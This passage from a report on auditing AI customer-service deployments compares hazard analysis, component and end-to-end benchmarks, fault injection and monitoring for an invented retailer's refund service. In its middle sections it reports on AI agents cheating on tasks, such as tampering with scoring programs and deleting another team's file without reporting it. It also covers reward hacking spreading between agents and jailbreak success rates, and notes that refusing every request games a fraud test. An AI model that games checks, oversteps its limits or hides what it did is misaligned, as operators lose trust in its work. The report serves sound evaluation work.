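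The score for scenarios looks too generous. The lists included hazards from the handbook's other examples, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those. One described a satellite that could not collect scientific data, which is irrelevant to aircraft brakes. The judges still marked all 22 as correct and useful. The handbook may also have been in GPT-4o's training data, as Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge. The figures don't show how many hazards the model missed, which matters more to an auditor than a few useless suggestions.

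Hazard analyses from newer language models still need checking. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that tools built on language models can cite safety standards that don't apply or don't exist. These tools can also write requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe", and fail to record which prompt produced which result. An auditor would have to redo much of such an analysis before using it as evidence.

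Tetteh and colleagues built a tool to prevent some of these errors. For every controller and command, it creates four slots, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip the difficult ones without explanation. The tool also logs every call to the model and blocks the report's release if its checks find errors, unless an engineer gives a written reason for overriding them.

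The researchers then applied STPA to the tool itself and derived rules for its use. Adding 21 of the rules to the prompt raised the model's average safety score on 20 difficult test prompts from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 derived all eight rules for governing the tool, while a weaker pair derived only three.

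The tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system when run with models from five vendors. These lists are hard to compare because models use different words for the same thing. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between two models only because they had given the controllers different names. An auditor who runs two models as a check would have to read both lists instead of relying on an automatic score.

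The slots also cover only the commands in the control structure, which the model itself draws. If the model left out the agents' ability to lock an account, the table would look complete but have no entries for locking one. To catch such omissions, the auditor can use the blueprint, the tool permissions and interviews with staff to make a separate list of commands, and compare it with the model's list before reading any of the scenarios.

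## Comparison with tests of components and of the whole service

A hazard analysis can list the ways a refund might go wrong, but neither it nor a service blueprint shows whether a mistake happens once a year or 20 times a day. To find out how often something fails, somebody has to run it many times and count the failures.

### Testing one component

A component evaluation tests one component on its own inputs and outputs. The invented retailer could give its retrieval tool 500 questions about refunds, each with a known correct rule. If the tool gets 490 right, its measured accuracy is 98 percent, and its true accuracy is probably between about 96 and 99 percent. The software team can rerun the test with little effort whenever it changes the search settings, and if accuracy drops, the team knows which component to look at.

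Public evaluations compare models in much the same way. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

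Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 percent. If a retailer replaced one of these with the other, only the model's name would change on its blueprint.

The scores are too imprecise to rank models that are close together. Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1. An average over scenarios also doesn't show whether the cheating is concentrated in a few of them. A model would score 4 percent if it cheated in every run of one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheated in 4 percent of the runs of each scenario. The difference would matter to a retailer whose service resembled the scenario where the model always cheated, so the retailer should look at the results for each environment, which Gray Swan also publishes. Gray Swan pays for the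 public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Testers can mean different things by cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute counted a model as cheating in its evaluations if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. A language model read the full record of each run and labelled it. Because the labelling model may have missed some cases, the institute treats its results as lower bounds. An auditor should check how the two organisations defined and detected cheating before comparing their figures.

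A failure rate also leaves out how bad the failures are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calculates risk by multiplying the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations, scored as 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If two chat models each broke a rule in 2 percent of tasks, but one committed only low-severity violations and the other only high-severity ones, their risks would be 0.005 and 0.02. The paper leaves this risk figure out of its overall reliability score because a good average could hide a rare catastrophe.

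### Multiplying the rates

Suppose an invented deployment sends every case through five components in a row. Each handles 98 percent of cases correctly, one component's failures don't affect another's, and nobody downstream repairs a mistake. The share of cases that come through correctly is then

0.98^5 ≈ 0.904, or 90.4 percent.

The five components have four handoffs between them. If each handoff loses or distorts something important in another 2 percent of cases, the share falls to

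0.98^9 ≈ 0.834, or 83.4 percent.

Out of 10,000 cases, about 1,660 would fail instead of about 960. The handoffs cause the extra 700 failures, and testing the five components separately would not reveal any of them.

A retailer can't work out the losses at its handoffs from an overall success rate. If each of the five components scored 98 percent on 500 test questions, their true rates could all be as low as 96.4 percent, which alone would reduce the overall rate to about 83 percent. An 83 percent overall rate could therefore mean bad handoffs or components slightly worse than their scores suggested. Someone has to test the handoffs directly to tell which.

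The assumption of independence is often wrong too, because parts may share a supplier, a prompt or an outdated document. Of the 10,000 cases, only 200 would go wrong if all nine parts failed on the same cases, and 1,800 would if no two parts failed on the same case. So when all the parts have to work, a shared cause reduces the number of failed cases, and 1,660 is already close to the maximum of 1,800.

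The opposite is true of parts meant to catch one another's mistakes. Suppose the retailer's chat model makes 2,000 false promises a month, and two checks each miss 10 percent of them. If the checks fail independently, about 20 promises get past both. If both checks rely on the same outdated text, they may miss the same 200.

One component's behaviour can also change another's failure rate, so a rate measured in isolation no longer applies. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing that a teammate had cheated and passed. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

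Such copying could make a safeguard much weaker than it appears. Suppose a deployment has a second agent redo each task to check the first, and each agent cheats on 2 percent of tasks when working alone. If they cheat independently, both cheat on 4 tasks in 10,000. If the second agent can see the first one's accepted work and copies its cheats at the rate Vaid measured, both cheat on 188 in 10,000.

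Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the first cheat, 34 percent of the agents that saw it still cheated. On new problems, with no cheat to copy, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record. An auditor should therefore mark on the blueprint which agents can read one another's past work, including work that a reviewer rejected.

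Failures can also bunch together in time. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) sorted 13,824 public reports of faults in Model Context Protocol tools by type and persistence. Of these reports, 91 percent concerned faults that would recur on every call until somebody fixed them. People are more likely to report a fault that persists, so the real share is probably lower. Still, 200 failures in a month of 10,000 cases could be spread out at about seven a day or come from one 14-hour outage, and a retailer would prepare for these differently.

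### Testing whole conversations

An end-to-end evaluation tests whether the whole deployment brings a case to the right result. The best-known family of such tests for customer service began with *τ-bench* (2024). In it, a language model plays a customer with a particular goal, and an agent has to help using tools while following a written policy. The original version has 115 retail tasks, including returns, and 50 airline tasks.

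*Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that an agent passes only if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contain all the information the task requires. The double refund of the kettle would fail such a test even though the conversation looked fine, because the database would contain two payments. The test would not show whether the model, the tool or the missing reply was responsible.

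Later versions are harder. In τ²-bench, the customer can also act through tools, so the two have to coordinate. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) added a banking service in which the agent has to find the rules in 698 documents on 71 topics, and some of the tools it needs are mentioned only in those documents. This tests the handoff between search and action, which also matters in the refund service.

When *τ-Knowledge* came out in March 2026, the leading models solved only about a quarter of the banking tasks. Sierra, which develops the benchmark, later reported that about 63 percentage points of possible improvement remained. By December, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3 percent, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5. The gap between first and third is smaller than one task out of 97, so the order means very little. It is unclear from the published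 summary whether the newest GPT and Claude models were tested, so these may not be the best scores possible today.

The banking tasks are meant to be hard, and a refund rule that fits on one page is much easier to find, so the retailer shouldn't conclude that its chat model would mishandle half of all refund requests. Scores like these are better for comparing models on similar work than for predicting how a particular service will do.

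An average score doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. *Learning on the Job* (2026) explains that the family's stricter measure, pass^*k*, counts a task only if the agent solves it in all *k* independent trials. An agent with a 51.3 percent chance of solving each task would solve a given task four times in a row only 6.9 percent of the time (0.513^4). Another agent that always solved the same 51.3 percent of tasks would score 51.3 percent on both measures. The second agent would be much easier to build a service around, because the retailer could send the tasks it always fails straight to staff.

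Rabanser and colleagues measure this consistency for each task as (2*p* − 1)^2, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. A task the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and one it solves half the time scores 0. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and also measured how well agents cope with disturbances and predict their own failures. Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of new models, even though accuracy rose.

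End-to-end scores can be wrong, too. In December 2025, Princeton HAL removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* page because the agent's file of demonstrations contained examples from the test. The simulated customers are another weakness. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that people playing the customers in *τ-bench* tasks behaved differently from the language models that usually play them. The retailer could reduce this problem by basing its tests on real chats, with the customers' typing errors and changes of mind left in.

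### What a simulated service leaves out

The coffee-machine case would probably pass an end-to-end test that covered only the software. The simulated customer writes on day 29, the expected result is one new case in the agents' queue, and the chat model creates it. To find the error, the retailer would have to test the whole service, including the staff, the manual and a two-day wait. Few companies can run such a test thousands of times, because real people have to read the cases.

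A policy change causes a different problem. Somebody has to write down the correct outcome of every task, and that answer key can go out of date. If the testers in the toaster case had taken their answers from the outdated text, they would have marked the false promise as correct. When the published policy changes, somebody has to update the key to match it the same day.

Most end-to-end tests also assume that customers want something legitimate. *FraudBench* (2026) instead has a caller try to trick a banking agent into doing something unsafe. The right response may then be to refuse, escalate or leave a fraud control in place, so an agent that tries to complete every request will do badly. The retailer needs both kinds of test, because a chat model could get a perfect score on a fraud test by refusing every request.

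Finding rare failures requires more runs than most benchmarks have. The retailer would need about 3,000 conversations that resembled its real traffic to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. Testers can save time by writing rare cases themselves, but they first have to think of them. A list of fail points or the unsafe control actions from STPA can help them do that.

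### Whether a model can be safe on its own

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety is not a property of an AI model. In one of their examples, a model is asked to write an email urging somebody to open an attachment. The email may be ordinary office correspondence or phishing, and the model has no access to the attachment. A model that refused all such requests would be useless for office work. On this view, much of the protection has to come from outside the model, such as from filters in the recipient's email system.

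The refund service supports their argument, because no test of the chat model would have found the staff manual's error of counting to the wrong day. Li's results also support it, since the tool's contract affected duplicates far more than the choice of model did.

Some dangerous abilities are best tested in the model itself. In the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both models broke into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. The institute had switched off their safeguards against cyber misuse, so the results don't describe the services that the public uses. Switching them off was sensible because a developer has to know what a model can do before deciding how strong its safeguards must be, and because the ability is still there if somebody gets around the safeguards or puts the same model into another product.

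Gray Swan's results on cheating also count against the strongest form of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, that safety depends only on a model's surroundings. Cheating rates differed by a factor of almost 80 between models in the same 25 scenarios. But surroundings matter too, since the agents in Vaid's results behaved very differently when only their surroundings changed. It seems most accurate to treat a failure rate as belonging to a model in a particular setting.

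The two kinds of evidence can be combined. Gray Swan also measures how often attempts to get help with chemical weapons break through a model's safeguards, and reports a rate of 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, somebody who made 50 would have about a 51 percent chance of breaking through at least once. If the service closed the account after three attempts, the chance would be about 4 percent, though somebody who opened a second account would get three more attempts. The 1.4 percent rate comes from a test of the model, while the limit on attempts is part of the deployment.

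### Breaking handoffs on purpose

Component tests and end-to-end tests do not check each handoff between components separately, and a blueprint can help testers do so. Each arrow on the blueprint marks a handoff to test, and the written record for that handoff gives the expected result. Without the record's entry on delay or refusal, for example, a tester could delay a reply but could not tell whether the deployment had responded correctly.

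In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a failure and observe what the rest of the system does. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) lists faults to inject into tools: timeouts, unavailable tools, malformed output, changed formats, partial responses, outdated context and contradictory evidence. It tests separately for answers that are wrong but plausible, since these don't cause an error message. The table applies some of these faults to the invented refund service, and its last column lists checks for live cases.

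| Handoff | Deliberate fault | Correct response | Check on live cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model to retrieval tool | Return last year's refund rule | Software compares the rule's version with the published policy and stops the case | Version of the rule used in each case |
| Chat model to refund tool | Pay, then withhold the reply | One payment, however often the model asks | Orders with more than one payment |
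| Chat model to human agents | Remove the request date from the summary | The queue returns the summary as incomplete | Share of summaries with every field filled |
| Queue to human agent | Hold a day-29 request for two days | The agent pays | Cases about to pass day 30 |
| Human agent to customer | Have the filter block the reply | The agent rewrites it the same day | Decisions with no reply sent |

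Testing every combination of twelve types of fault, five handoffs and the four types of refund case would take 240 tests, or 1,200 runs if each test were run five times. The retailer could start with the fail points it has already marked and add others when something surprising happens.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents software that makes such tests repeatable. It records an agent's calls to its real tools and their responses, then runs the agent again with one response changed. The software replays the recorded responses to matching calls and switches to the live tools once the agent does something different. The retailer could use this on a copy of its payment system to reproduce the double refund. It would withhold the payment number, confirm that the second payment goes through, add an idempotency key and run the same fault again to check the repair.

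Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest 77. When agents failed, they usually used an incorrect tool output confidently instead of crashing, so a monitor that looked only for error messages would have missed most of the failures.

Iannillo and colleagues found larger effects. Their software sits between an agent and its tools and can alter a result, return an error, delay a reply or withhold it. They matched the mix of faults to the reports they had collected, so most of the faults were permanent errors. They gave 25 tasks to two open models in three agent frameworks, running each combination three times. A language model scored the results out of 10.

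Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23. The agents still finished at least 88 percent of their runs in every combination of model and framework, compared with at least 95 percent without faults, so a manager who counted finished runs would have seen only a small decline. The drop in score varied by task, from 19 percent on one that converted units to 97 percent on one that needed live data about games.

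The unit conversions show why a tester should check how an answer was produced as well as whether it is right. In one run, an agent did every conversion from memory instead of using the tool. It scored 9.8 for fulfilling the request and 1.2 for its use of tools. Working from memory is fine for converting miles to kilometres, since the conversion factor never changes. But a chat model that quoted the refund rule from memory might be right for months, then wrong once the retailer changed the rule.

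The larger model did not cope better than the smaller one, although it had six times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). These results are weak evidence about the strongest models of December 2026, because both models came from the same family and the results are too uncertain to rule out a modest difference between them. The choice of framework seemed to matter more. In one framework the agent tended to try a different tool after a failure, while in the other two it more often stopped using tools. But the frameworks exposed agents to different numbers of faults, and Iannillo and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

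Their tests would not have covered the kettle or coffee machine cases. When their software drops a reply, it apparently never passes the request to the tool, so trying again is safe. In the kettle case, the tool had already paid. The two situations look identical to the model, and a tester who simulated only the first might conclude that retrying works well. Temporary faults like the lost reply were also too rare in the experiment to measure. The software did not return results with parts missing, which would have been the closest equivalent to the missing request date. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) does include partial responses, but its models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are long out of date. The retailer would have to write its own tests for dropped fields, and could use its blueprint to choose which fields to drop.

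Tests that involve the staff have to be small. The retailer's agents normally have time for only two extra cases a day, so 20 test cases would take ten working days. It seems fair to tell the agents that some cases are tests, but not which ones, and to use the results to repair the handoff rather than to grade whoever opened the case.

### Watching whether cases arrive complete

Deliberate faults show how a deployment responds to problems that somebody thought of. Monitoring can find others, and some of the most useful checks simply compare counts at the two ends of an arrow in the blueprint. If the chat model's log shows 600 escalations in a quarter but the queue received only 588 cases, twelve customers are waiting for staff who never received their cases. This check would have caught the toaster case, which never reached the queue.

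The retailer can also have software reject any summary with an empty field. This would catch a missing date once the form had a field for it, but it would not have caught the problem with the stolen account, where every field was filled in. Somebody therefore also has to compare a sample of summaries with the chats. If 100 randomly chosen summaries are all accurate, as many as 3 percent of the rest could still be misleading, or about 15 of the other 500 in a quarter.

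Timing is easier to monitor, because the software has the delivery and request dates. While the manual still has agents count to the day of the decision, the queue can move any case close to day 30 to the front and alert the customer-service manager. This would have saved the coffee-machine refund if an agent had been free that day. It would also delay other customers, so the retailer should use it only until it corrects the manual.
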